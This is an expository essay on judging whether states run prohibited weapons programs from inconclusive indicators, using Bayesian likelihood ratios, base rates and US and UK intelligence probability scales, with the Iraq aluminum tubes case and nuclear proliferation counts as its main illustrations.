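# Judging weapons intent from weak evidence: intelligence methods, their record, and ambiguous AI programs

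## The problem of inferring purpose, and the basic tools

Intelligence agencies and international inspectors often have to judge whether a state is working on weapons that it has promised not to build. They seldom have direct proof, so they work from indicators, which are observations that bear on whether a prohibited program exists but don't prove it. Most weapons programs also rely on dual-use goods, skills and buildings, which serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and pesticides and nerve agents share much of their chemistry. Some AI developers raise a similar doubt, because their chips and models can serve a hospital or an army. The methods for weighing such evidence come partly from probability theory and partly from the agencies' own rules. US agencies rewrote many of those rules after their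 analysts wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons.

An invented case shows why purpose is hard to infer. A state builds a chemical plant outside a provincial town and declares that it will make pesticide. Analysts abroad suspect it will make nerve agent, and they have four pieces of evidence. The state bought the reaction vessels through trading companies that hid the final buyer, soldiers guard the perimeter, the chief engineer spent ten years at a military research institute, and the ventilation system is far heavier than those pesticide makers in neighbouring countries install.

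An official could explain each of these signs by saying that suppliers raise their prices once they hear the country's name, that thieves have stripped other factories in the district, that the military institute was for decades the only place that trained chemical engineers, and that the plant's designers copied a strict foreign safety code. No single sign is conclusive and each explanation is plausible, but it is less clear whether all four explanations are plausible together.

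### Existence and purpose

Nobody in this case doubts that the plant exists. The dispute is over the purpose question (what a known activity is for), not the existence question (whether a hidden activity is there at all). Real disputes often start over existence and then get stuck on purpose. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how this happened with Iran. In August 2002 a dissident group revealed two undisclosed nuclear sites, a uranium enrichment facility at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. By March 2003 a private research institute had published commercial satellite images of the construction at Natanz and identified two large underground halls for enrichment. So within about seven months outsiders knew a good deal about what Iran was building.

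The purpose of Iran's undeclared nuclear work was unclear. In November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reported that Iran had failed over an extended period to declare nuclear material and where it had processed it. The agency also found "no evidence" that these undeclared activities belonged to a weapons program. Even the secrecy around Natanz was ambiguous. Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to disclose a new facility only six months before bringing nuclear material into it, so building one without telling the agency was not yet a breach.

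Inspections are better at showing what exists than what it is for. Treverton recalls that in 1992, after press reports of secret facilities, Iran let IAEA inspectors visit every site they chose, and they reported that everything they saw was consistent with the peaceful use of nuclear power. That finding was weaker evidence of peaceful intent than it sounds, because a weapons program in its early years would also look largely consistent with peaceful use. An observation helps distinguish between two purposes only to the extent that it is more probable under one than the other.

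A government may also not have decided whether to build weapons, a possibility that the choice between "prohibited" and "innocent" leaves out. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2012 that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons and that his agencies did not know whether it would decide to build them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

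Analysts who put numbers on their evidence can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far four inconclusive signs should change their judgment. They start with the base rate, which is how often prohibited programs occur among comparable states or projects. They then adjust it using each sign's likelihood ratio, or diagnosticity, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the program is prohibited than if it is innocent.

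The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% means one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1:9. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The reason the rule is so short lies in a cancellation. Write H for "the program is prohibited", I for "it is innocent" and E for the sign. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after seeing E as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(E|H) means the probability of E if H is true. For I it gives P(E|I) × P(I) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second removes P(E), the awkward overall probability of seeing the sign, and leaves

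P(H|E) / P(I|E) = [P(H) / P(I)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|I)]

which is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With several independent signs, the analyst multiplies by each ratio in turn, in any order.

Suppose the base rate is 10%, meaning that one in ten plants comparable to the pesticide plant conceals a weapons line. The prior odds are then 1:9. If the four signs are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, together they multiply the odds by 81. The result is 81:9, or 9:1, which is a probability of 90%.

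Counting plants gives the same result and may be easier to trust. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 such plants are prohibited, and each sign appears at 60% of the prohibited plants and 20% of the innocent ones, a ratio of 3.

| Signs present | Prohibited plants with all of them | Innocent plants with all of them | Odds | Probability of prohibited purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1:9 | 10% |
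| One | 6,000 | 18,000 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Two | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Three | 2,160 | 720 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Four | 1,296 | 144 | 9:1 | 90% |

The table shows why the official is wrong to explain the signs away one at a time. Any one sign, taken alone, does leave the plant three times more likely to be innocent than not, but he starts again from 10% after every explanation. The opposite mistake is to conclude from one sign with a ratio of 3 that the odds of a weapons program are now three to one, which ignores the nine innocent plants for every prohibited one.

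The figure of 90% rests on two assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the base rate. "Comparable plants" could mean all pesticide plants or only those in states that once made chemical weapons, and the two groups might have very different shares of hidden weapons lines. The second is that the signs are independent, both among plants with hidden weapons lines and among innocent plants, so that within either set one sign makes the others no more or less common. This could fail if the army owns the factory as a business, because ownership alone might account for the guards, the discreet purchasing and the engineer's old employer. It could also fail if the signs all come from one informant, or from sources that repeat each other.

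The ratio of 3 is also an assumption. In practice, analysts have to estimate it, and they can disagree sharply, as US agencies did over the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war. A probability of 90% doesn't settle what a government should do about the plant, because that depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

### Probability in words

Intelligence agencies rarely publish odds. British analysts instead choose from a fixed list of words. According to *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they use words because most judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a bare percentage would look more precise than it is. The guide comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for these analysts and ties each word to a range of probabilities so that readers don't have to guess what it means.

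The US equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The two scales are close but not identical. ODNI first adopted the standards in 2007 and approved revised versions in 2015 and June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

| US terms (2015 text) | US range | UK term | UK range |
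|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
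| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

An analyst would start by calling a weapons purpose at the pesticide plant "very unlikely" or "highly unlikely", depending on the scale, and after four signs would call it "very likely" or "highly likely". After two signs, when the probability is exactly 50%, an American analyst could write "roughly even chance". A British analyst would have no term for it, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%.

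PHIA (2025) also asks that a judgment be testable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. It warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgments but don't commit the analyst to one.

### Analytic confidence

Analytic confidence describes how good the basis of a judgment is, as distinct from how probable the judged thing is. Two analysts may both put the pesticide plant at 90%. The first took the base rate from good records of past programs, and inspectors saw all four signs. The second guessed the base rate and has the signs from a defector who has been questioned only once. A single new report could change the second analyst's estimate a lot but would hardly change the first's.

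British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information and its sources, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. PHIA also has them state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how more work could reduce it. ODNI likewise lets analysts base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment and on their understanding of the topic. It also bars them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

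In a 2019 paper that ODNI released five years later, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that US analysts had put confidence levels into the 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons without explaining them. After that assessment, Congress required agencies to express uncertainty properly. The 2007 directive made confidence levels compulsory without defining them, so each agency worked out its own criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers complained that they could not tell what "high confidence" in a "probable" event meant, and in 2013 a deputy director ordered separate statements of likelihood and confidence in the president's daily brief and the most senior joint products.

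Stating probability and confidence separately did not end the confusion, and the university's researchers doubted that the two are fully independent. In their made-up example, an analyst could sensibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsense to write with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade. This seems right for a case like the pesticide plant, where only strong evidence could move an analyst from 10% to above 95%, and an analyst who distrusts the evidence should not give so high a probability. Low confidence goes more naturally with probabilities nearer the middle.

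The CIA's judgment on the origin of COVID-19 is an example. In January 2025 the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, according to a spokesperson's statement reproduced in CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The statement combined a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, which ODNI forbids in analytic products. The CIA's analysts had reviewed existing material, without new intelligence, and still regarded both origins as plausible. In 2021 a joint summary by the US Intelligence Community reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, leaned towards natural exposure, also with low confidence. The agencies did agree then on purpose, judging that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

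In 2023 the US Intelligence Community attributed its agencies' disagreement over COVID-19's origin largely to how they weighed intelligence reporting, scientific publications and the gaps in both. When evidence is thin, small differences in weighting can put one agency's probability for an explanation above 50% and another's below it. According to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026), US agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion in June 2026.

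### National Intelligence Estimates and the 2005 commission

US agencies deliver their most authoritative judgments of this kind in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment on one subject. Treverton describes how the agencies make one. A senior policymaker, Congress or the National Intelligence Council itself requests it. One or two of the council's national intelligence officers draw up terms of reference, and an analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes the draft. Each agency reviews the draft separately, and then their representatives go through it together line by line. For the 2007 estimate on Iran, this line-by-line review took several rounds of several days each. The agency heads give final approval, and an agency that disagrees can record a dissent.

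The main judgments of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq were that Baghdad possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the war, reported that Iraq had possessed neither chemical nor biological weapons and had not restarted any of its weapons programs.

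President George W. Bush had already set up the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction in February 2004, under Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) opens with a letter in which the commissioners call the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The causes they name include poor collection, serious analytical errors, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The same failure can occur in the pesticide case, where a reader who is told "very likely" but not the base rate or whether the signs are independent cannot tell what the judgment depends on. ODNI's later standards require analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it,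 and to explain what follows if it is wrong.

The commissioners found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, but the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes that they did not examine how policymakers used it. Even without pressure, analysts were not necessarily free to express doubt. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department had backed the nuclear judgment because it "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny it. Analysts across the agencies presumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had in the past, and dismissed evidence that it had none.

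Iraq was a false alarm, in which analysts judged an innocent program to be prohibited. The commissioners also found something closer to the opposite error, a miss, in Afghanistan, where al Qaeda's biological weapons research was further along than the agencies had judged before the 2001 invasion. The agencies did better on Libya, correctly judging that the government was trying to enrich uranium but somewhat overestimating its ability to produce nuclear weapons.

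## What a single sign is worth

In the arithmetic for the pesticide plant, each sign had a likelihood ratio of 3, because 60% of prohibited plants and 20% of innocent ones showed it. The ratio depends on both percentages, so an analyst who knows only that 60% of weapons plants have heavy ventilation can't yet tell whether heavy ventilation is a reason to worry.

### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is the ratio P(E|H) / P(E|I) from Bayes' rule, where E is the observed sign, H is a prohibited program and I is an innocent one. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a prohibited program, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The table applies four pairs of percentages to a base rate of 10% and treats the signs as independent.

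| Prohibited programs that show the sign | Innocent programs that show it | Ratio | Probability after one such sign | Probability after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 19% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 1% | 3 | 25% | 90% |

Four signs with a ratio of 1.2 only about double the odds, from 1:9 to roughly 2:9, and it would take about twelve to reach even odds. This is why readers learn so little from the phrase "consistent with a weapons program." It means that the sign would not be surprising in a weapons program (the first column), but leaves out how common the sign is in innocent programs (the second). A sign that 95% of weapons programs show is consistent with a weapons program, but it is worthless as evidence if 95% of innocent programs show it too. A rare sign can be good evidence if it is much rarer in innocent programs, as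 the last row shows.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If 60% of prohibited plants and 20% of innocent ones have heavy ventilation, then 40% of prohibited plants and 80% of innocent ones lack it. An inspector who finds ordinary ventilation has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and should halve the odds that the plant is prohibited.

### The tubes that Iraq ordered

One of the most damaging mistakes about a single sign concerned aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructed the purchase from interviews with the traders. In 2000 Iraq's arms-production organization asked a Baghdad merchant to obtain 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. A trading company in Jordan advertised for a supplier, and an Australian firm arranged for a Chinese factory to make them. The tubes were 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick,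 and were made of 7075-T6, a very strong alloy. Jordan seized the first container, of about 2,000 tubes, in mid-2001.

UN resolutions barred Iraq from buying such tubes outside UN channels whatever it meant to do with them, so "innocent" here means only "not nuclear". The tubes could become gas centrifuge rotors, the thin-walled cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. They could also become the bodies of small artillery rockets, which Iraq already made. The question was which use Iraq intended.

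The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, agreed. In November 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) acknowledged that the tubes might be rocket motor cases or launch tubes, but called their specifications "consistent with" earlier Iraqi rotor designs. The October 2002 estimate presented this as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department, whose laboratories held most of the government's centrifuge expertise, disagreed about the tubes and thought they were more likely meant for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that technical judgment.

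### The case for centrifuges

The CIA's analysts had reasons that looked good in 2002. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had uncovered an Iraqi nuclear program much larger than any intelligence service had suspected, and Iraq had gone on hiding parts of it. The analysts did not want to be fooled again. This history bears on the base rate and not on the tubes, but it made them more willing to see the tubes as a sign of a nuclear program.

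The CIA's analysts also had a technical argument. Before 1991, Iraq had experimented with an old American centrifuge design, named after the physicist Jesse Beams, that used aluminum rotors with walls more than 3 millimeters thick. It later moved to better machines with carbon-fiber rotors, but only with help from German engineers. The analysts reasoned that under sanctions Iraq would build what it could manage alone, even if that was a poor machine. A contractor spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute without breaking it, and the 2002 estimate reported this as a rough indication that the tubes would work as rotors. Every agency accepted that the tubes could be made into rotors.

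The purchase looked furtive, too. The Jordanian company's owner told the supplier that a Canadian firm would machine the tubes into flanges and pulleys for cars. In an account that National Review reproduced, an Iraqi agent claimed they were for race-car parts in Lebanon. Later orders specified tighter tolerances, meaning smaller permitted deviations from the stated dimensions. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as high enough to suggest a priority project. It also cited other dual-use purchases, such as magnets and balancing machines, as supporting signs.

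The most influential argument came from outside the CIA. In September 2002 the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in foreign conventional weapons, judged that tubes with this material and these tolerances were "highly unlikely" to be meant for rocket motor cases. If that was right, rockets were nearly ruled out as the main alternative explanation, and even an imperfect fit with centrifuges was enough to make them the likely purpose.

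### The rocket that nobody looked up

The army center was wrong, and its analysts could have discovered this. Iraq made an 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from an Italian air-to-ground rocket, the Medusa. The 2005 presidential commission on weapons intelligence noted in its *Case Study* of Iraq that the tubes had the same alloy and precisely the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Those dimensions included the wall thickness, which the army center had thought too great for a rocket.

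The center called the tolerances "excessive" for a rocket, but its analysts later told the commission's staff that they had not known the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. The Energy Department had circulated the Nasser's dimensions in August 2001, but the center's two main rocket analysts said they never received the report. In early September 2002, the CIA turned down an officer's suggestion that it obtain the Medusa's specifications, because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

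The alloy was not rare in rockets either. Defense Department engineers told the commission that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in theirs, and Albright points to an American helicopter rocket whose motor chamber uses the same alloy. The price was also ordinary. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube, though for tubes without the tight tolerances.

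Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency recognized the tubes early in the summer of 2001. After the Gulf War, Iraq had declared 160,000 rocket tubes of the same size, and inspectors had seen thousands of them in the 1990s. Department of Energy analysts recorded that more than 65,000 remained in 1996. By 1998, according to Albright, rocket production and spoilage had cut the stock to about 50,000, so an order for 60,000 more looked like restocking. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* records that in March 2003, days before the invasion, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

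Some invented numbers show how much the ratio depended on how likely a rocket program was to order such tubes. Suppose a centrifuge program would order them half of the time. If a rocket program would do so only one time in twenty, the ratio is 10, and an analyst who began at even odds ends up 91% confident that the tubes are for centrifuges. If a rocket program would also order them half of the time, the ratio is 1 and the analyst stays at 50%. The engineering argument over rotors could not have mattered as much, because even if a centrifuge program had been certain to order such tubes, the ratio would only have doubled.

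The real ratio was probably well below 1. A factory making Nasser 81 rockets needs tubes of exactly this diameter, bore and wall. A centrifuge designer could choose among many sizes and would match these dimensions only by coincidence or by copying the rocket as a disguise.

### Fitting a centrifuge to the tubes

The CIA's estimate for the centrifuge side was also too generous, although the commission thought this question was closer. In July 2001 the CIA's main analyst on the tubes, a former engineer in the American centrifuge program, presented his case to the inspectors in Vienna. According to Albright, the analyst had compared the tubes with a postwar design named after Gernot Zippe, one of its developers, and found a similar mass. Energy Department experts had pointed out that he had left out the end caps and an internal baffle. He added them and offset the extra mass by thinning the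 wall in his design from 3.3 millimeters to 1. The tubes would also have to be cut to less than half their length.

Some critics concluded that the CIA had designed a centrifuge around the tubes. Under Bayes' rule, this is a fault because the probability that a centrifuge program would order these tubes is the probability that it would choose such a design, times the probability that the design would call for such tubes. Adjusting the design to fit the tubes raises the second probability but lowers the first, because the design becomes more peculiar. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that Iraq's prewar carbon-fiber machine could do four to five times the work of one built from these tubes, and Energy Department experts doubted that Iraq would go back to a design so much less capable.

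The tight tolerances were also odd for a centrifuge. They were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and a workshop that planned to machine away two-thirds of the wall had little reason to pay for a precise wall. The Energy Department agreed that the specifications looked excessive for a rocket, but noted that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment. When a feature is strange under both explanations, analysts have to compare how strange it is under each.

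Nobody had seen the other centrifuge parts either. The 2002 estimate put the number of centrifuges needed for two bombs a year at 25,000. Each machine would also have needed a bearing at the top and another at the bottom, a casing and two end caps, which makes 125,000 more parts in all. The tube order had been easy to detect because the Jordanian company had posted it on a trade website, so orders for these parts should have turned up too. If a real centrifuge program had a 60% chance of exposing at least one such order, and a rocket program had none, then finding no order has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for centrifuges over rockets.

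### The cover story

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials much the same. The commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they treated contrary facts as signs of deception and then took the deception as evidence for the theory.

A government building rockets would very probably say so. A government building centrifuges might also say "rockets", or might claim that the tubes were for pumps or vehicles. Iraq's statement was therefore at most as probable if the tubes were for centrifuges as if they were for rockets, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1. Analysts who distrusted Iraq could fairly give its explanation no weight, but they had no grounds for counting it as evidence of centrifuges.

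The smuggling and the false stories about car parts deserved similar treatment, because importing the goods for rockets was also illegal and any buyer would have had to hide it.

### What investigators found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* chapter (2004) concluded that Iraq's interest in the tubes was "best explained" by its 81-millimeter rockets. By 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed, although the agency had not published a correction. The search also explained the tolerances, but the figures fit the rocket explanation less well than the outcome might suggest.

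| Tubes | Permitted outer diameter | Permitted inner diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0–81.4 mm | 74.4–74.9 mm |
| Imported from Germany, late 1980s | 80.8–81.2 mm | 74.1–74.5 mm |
| Sought abroad after 2000 | 80.9–81.0 mm | 74.4–74.5 mm |
| Made in Iraq, 2003 | 80.9–81.2 mm | 74.4–74.6 mm |

Iraq was asking for more precision than its rockets had needed before, so the army center had guessed correctly about the numbers. It still drew the wrong conclusion because it asked what a rocket requires instead of what Iraqi rocket engineers would order.

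The Iraqi engineers had several reasons to order tubes made more precisely than they needed. Their rockets scattered badly, and in 2000 a committee of 17 tried to fix this by making the rocket bodies more uniform in mass. The head of Iraq's arms industry was pressing the committee for quick results, and by one account its members tightened the specifications without a detailed analysis, believing this would help. The lead production engineer demanded walls twice as uniform in thickness as he needed, apparently because he feared having to pay for rejected tubes. That fear was realistic, since Albright reports that the Baghdad merchant who failed to deliver the first order fled the country to avoid paying or going to jail. The tubes had a protective coating because uncoated German tubes had corroded in outdoor storage.

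The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged discrepancies in the explanation that the tubes were for rockets. In late 2002 Iraqi engineers decided that tubes made in Iraq to looser tolerances worked just as well, and the army approved them in January 2003, yet Iraq was still negotiating for high-precision tubes abroad when the war began. Iraq had also falsely told inspectors that its old German tubes met the new standard. Some of the rocket program's engineers had wanted to replace the weapon with a larger one that was easier to make. The Group attributed the continued buying mainly to bureaucratic momentum and fear of senior officials, along with the high cost of making tubes in Iraq, and judged the discrepancies insufficient to show a nuclear purpose.

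That judgment seems sound, but the physical record supports it better than the interviews do. Former centrifuge scientists denied any nuclear use, as they probably would have whichever reading was true. Investigators with access to Iraq's sites, documents and staff found no design work on an 81-millimeter aluminum rotor, which would be surprising if Iraq had been about to build thousands of them. They also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of thicker shafts in the same alloy, from which it could have made wider tubes better suited to centrifuges.

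### Estimating a ratio without data

In medicine, researchers can estimate how diagnostic a symptom is by counting how many sick and healthy people have it. Weapons analysts can rarely do the same, because few prohibited programs have come to light. Agencies also collect intelligence on suspects, so they have poor records of how often ordinary factories buy the same goods. Analysts may not learn the truth for years, and in the case of the tubes they learned it only after an invasion.

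The ratio also depends on how analysts describe the sign. They could describe the same shipment as "high-strength aluminum tubes, bought secretly," which might have a ratio slightly above 1 for centrifuges, or as "tubes with the exact dimensions of a rocket that Iraq already makes," which has a ratio far below 1. A fuller description is usually safer, as long as analysts don't select the details to suit one side. States can also shift the ratio by learning which purchases attract attention and avoiding them in their weapons programs.

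Analysts can still find substitutes for counts, and it is often easier to research how likely a sign would be under the innocent explanation. In the case of Iraq's aluminum tubes, nobody had ever run a large plant of Beams centrifuges, so no one could say what buyers for such a plant normally order. But many armies fire small rockets, and analysts could compare their designs, suppliers and prices. Iraq's declarations to inspectors also covered its past orders.

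Engineering tests can help if analysts run them for both explanations. Spinning a tube tests whether it could work as a rotor, and all sides already accepted that it could. Comparing it with a Nasser 81 body would have done more to settle the dispute. The order in which experts see evidence also matters. Rocket engineers could have written down what they expected Iraq to order before anyone showed them the tubes or told them the CIA's view.

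Equipment specialists may also need a check from outside their field. Kerr, a former senior intelligence officer, and three colleagues reviewed the prewar work on Iraq for the CIA. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) warned that purely technical analysis naturally tends to assemble scattered pieces into evidence of a coherent program. It also found that gaps in the intelligence had not led the agencies to question their basic assumptions.

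Analysts who know the ratio only roughly can carry a range through the calculation. At a base rate of 10%, a sign with a ratio between 1.5 and 4 gives a probability between 14% and 31%, which is fairly narrow. With four independent signs of the same quality, the range runs from 36% to 97%. A reader given only a middle figure would not know that, at the low end, the program is more likely innocent than not.

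## How common weapons programs are among states able to build them

The 90% figure for the pesticide plant assumed an invented base rate of 10%. If only one comparable plant in fifty conceals a weapons line, the prior odds are 1:49. The four signs multiply them by 81 as before, giving 81:49, or about 62%. On the US scale, the judgment that the plant is prohibited drops from "very likely" to "likely". The analyst would need six signs of the same quality, instead of four, to get back above 90%.

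Lowering the base rate from 10% to 2% divides the final odds of a weapons program by a little more than 5, whatever the evidence. This barely changes the probability when the evidence is strong. If the signs had a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000, the probability would be 99.9% with the higher base rate and 99.5% with the lower. With a single sign of ratio 3, it would be 25% or 6%. Weak signs can't move a judgment far from the base rate, so an analyst who relies on them needs that rate to be accurate.

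### Counting the nuclear cases

Researchers have estimated how common weapons programs are mainly from the history of nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists 31 countries known to have at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a program and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, although a summary from the paper's co-publisher gives 16 launched programs instead of 17.

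A base rate also needs a denominator, here the number of states that could have tried to build weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count a state as capable if it had a plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Getting enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and excluded 38 after finding at least five sources for each indicating that it had never pursued such plants. The remaining 31 countries built 241 plants from 1939 to 2012. The match with Bleek's 31 is a coincidence, because his list covers states interested in weapons and theirs covers states with the technology.

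Older measures of capability were looser. Singh and Way (2004) and Jo and Gartzke (2007) compiled widely used records of which states ran weapons programs. Jo and Gartzke also scored each state's capability, using an adapted list of indicators that included steel production and the number of chemical engineers. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score on this scale in 2001, although none of them could make the material for a bomb. Loose definitions also lead to alarming claims, such as a Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months, which Sagan (2010) called "clearly misleading".

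The table divides Bleek's 17 launched programs by three counts of the states that might have had one, which gives three base rates. It then updates each base rate using signs with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| States counted as comparable | Number | Share that launched a weapons program | Probability after one sign | Probability after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members today | 193 | 9% | 22% | 89% |
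| Operated a research reactor | 69 | 25% | 50% | 96% |
| Built an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 | 55% | 78% | 99% |

The shares are rough because they assume that all 17 states belong in each group. After one sign, an analyst could call a weapons program "unlikely", "roughly even" or "likely" on the US scale, depending only on how they define a capable state. After four independent signs, the three definitions give much closer answers.

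The share also depends on which states are counted in the numerator. Of the 31 states with sensitive plants, ten (32%) acquired weapons, while Fuhrmann and Tkach classify 22 (71%) as having built plants at least partly for military purposes. With so few states, reclassifying just three of the 17 would lower the share from 55% to 45%.

### Which states are comparable

Every state belongs to many groups, and each group has its own base rate of weapons programs. A country with an enrichment plant may also be a democracy, a US ally and a party to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference-class problem. The rules of probability don't determine which group is right, though some choices are clearly wrong.

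The easiest mistake is to count the same fact twice. An analyst who starts from the 55% rate for states with enrichment or reprocessing plants has already used the plant as evidence, and can't then treat it as a suspicious sign. In the table, the odds of having launched a program are 17:52 among the 69 states with research reactors and 17:14 among the 31 with sensitive plants. The second figure is 3.7 times the first, which is the likelihood ratio of owning such a plant if all 17 program states had one. Choosing the narrower reference class is therefore the same as updating on the plant, and an analyst should do only one of them.

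The shares in the table also count every state that ever launched a program, while analysts usually want to know whether a state has one now. If a typical program lasted ten years and a typical state had the technology for fifty, the 55% would fall to about 11% for any given year. An analyst who used 55% for the current year would start out far too suspicious.

At least eight of the 17 programs also violated no treaty commitment. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed them to keep their weapons, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Without these eight states, nine of the remaining 23 with sensitive plants (39%) launched a program, as did 15% of the remaining 61 with research reactors. These rates are better starting points for judging a treaty member, though some of the nine may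 have begun their programs before joining.

Old cases may be poor guides for another reason. Kaplow (2024) observes in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* that most statistical studies assume the same factors led states to seek weapons in 2010 as in 1945. Since 1945 the technology has become easier to obtain and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has come into force. States may now also have stronger reasons to want enrichment for energy security. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, countries are considering their own plants as protection against supply shocks, because Russia holds more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. If many of them build plants, the share of capable states that sought weapons during the Cold War would overstate the share that want them now.

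Nicholas Miller examined the historical record and found that the link between having nuclear energy and seeking nuclear weapons is weaker than people often assume. An energy program gives a state technical skills, but it also makes a parallel weapons program easier to detect and more likely to meet foreign pressure.

### When the data contain the analyst's own guess

A base rate is useful only if researchers know which programs were for weapons, and they still disagree about several countries. Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978 and announced it in November 1983. It refused international safeguards on the work, and between 1980 and 1982 it tried to make plutonium metal, the form that a bomb needs. Many scholars count this as a weapons effort. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German intelligence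 on Argentina and India, argues instead that Argentina probably never intended to build weapons, that its plant was not laid out to make bomb-grade uranium efficiently, and that the secrecy was largely a reaction to US policy.

The argument over Argentina also matters for other cases. Fuhrmann and Tkach classify a plant as military if sources link it to a weapons program, if it made or was meant to make bomb material, or if the armed forces helped build or run it. Analysts would like to weigh military involvement as evidence of a plant's purpose, but under the last rule it is enough to classify the plant as military. Anyone who used these classifications to check how often military plants have military involvement would find a strong association, partly because of the coding.

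How well secrecy indicates a weapons program also depends on whose count of programs an analyst trusts. Of the 31 states with sensitive plants, 21 built at least one covertly, and Fuhrmann and Tkach write that all 21 arguably had dedicated weapons programs. Bleek's list has only 17 launched programs, so at least four states that hid a plant are missing from it and, on his count, are evidence against treating secrecy as a sign.

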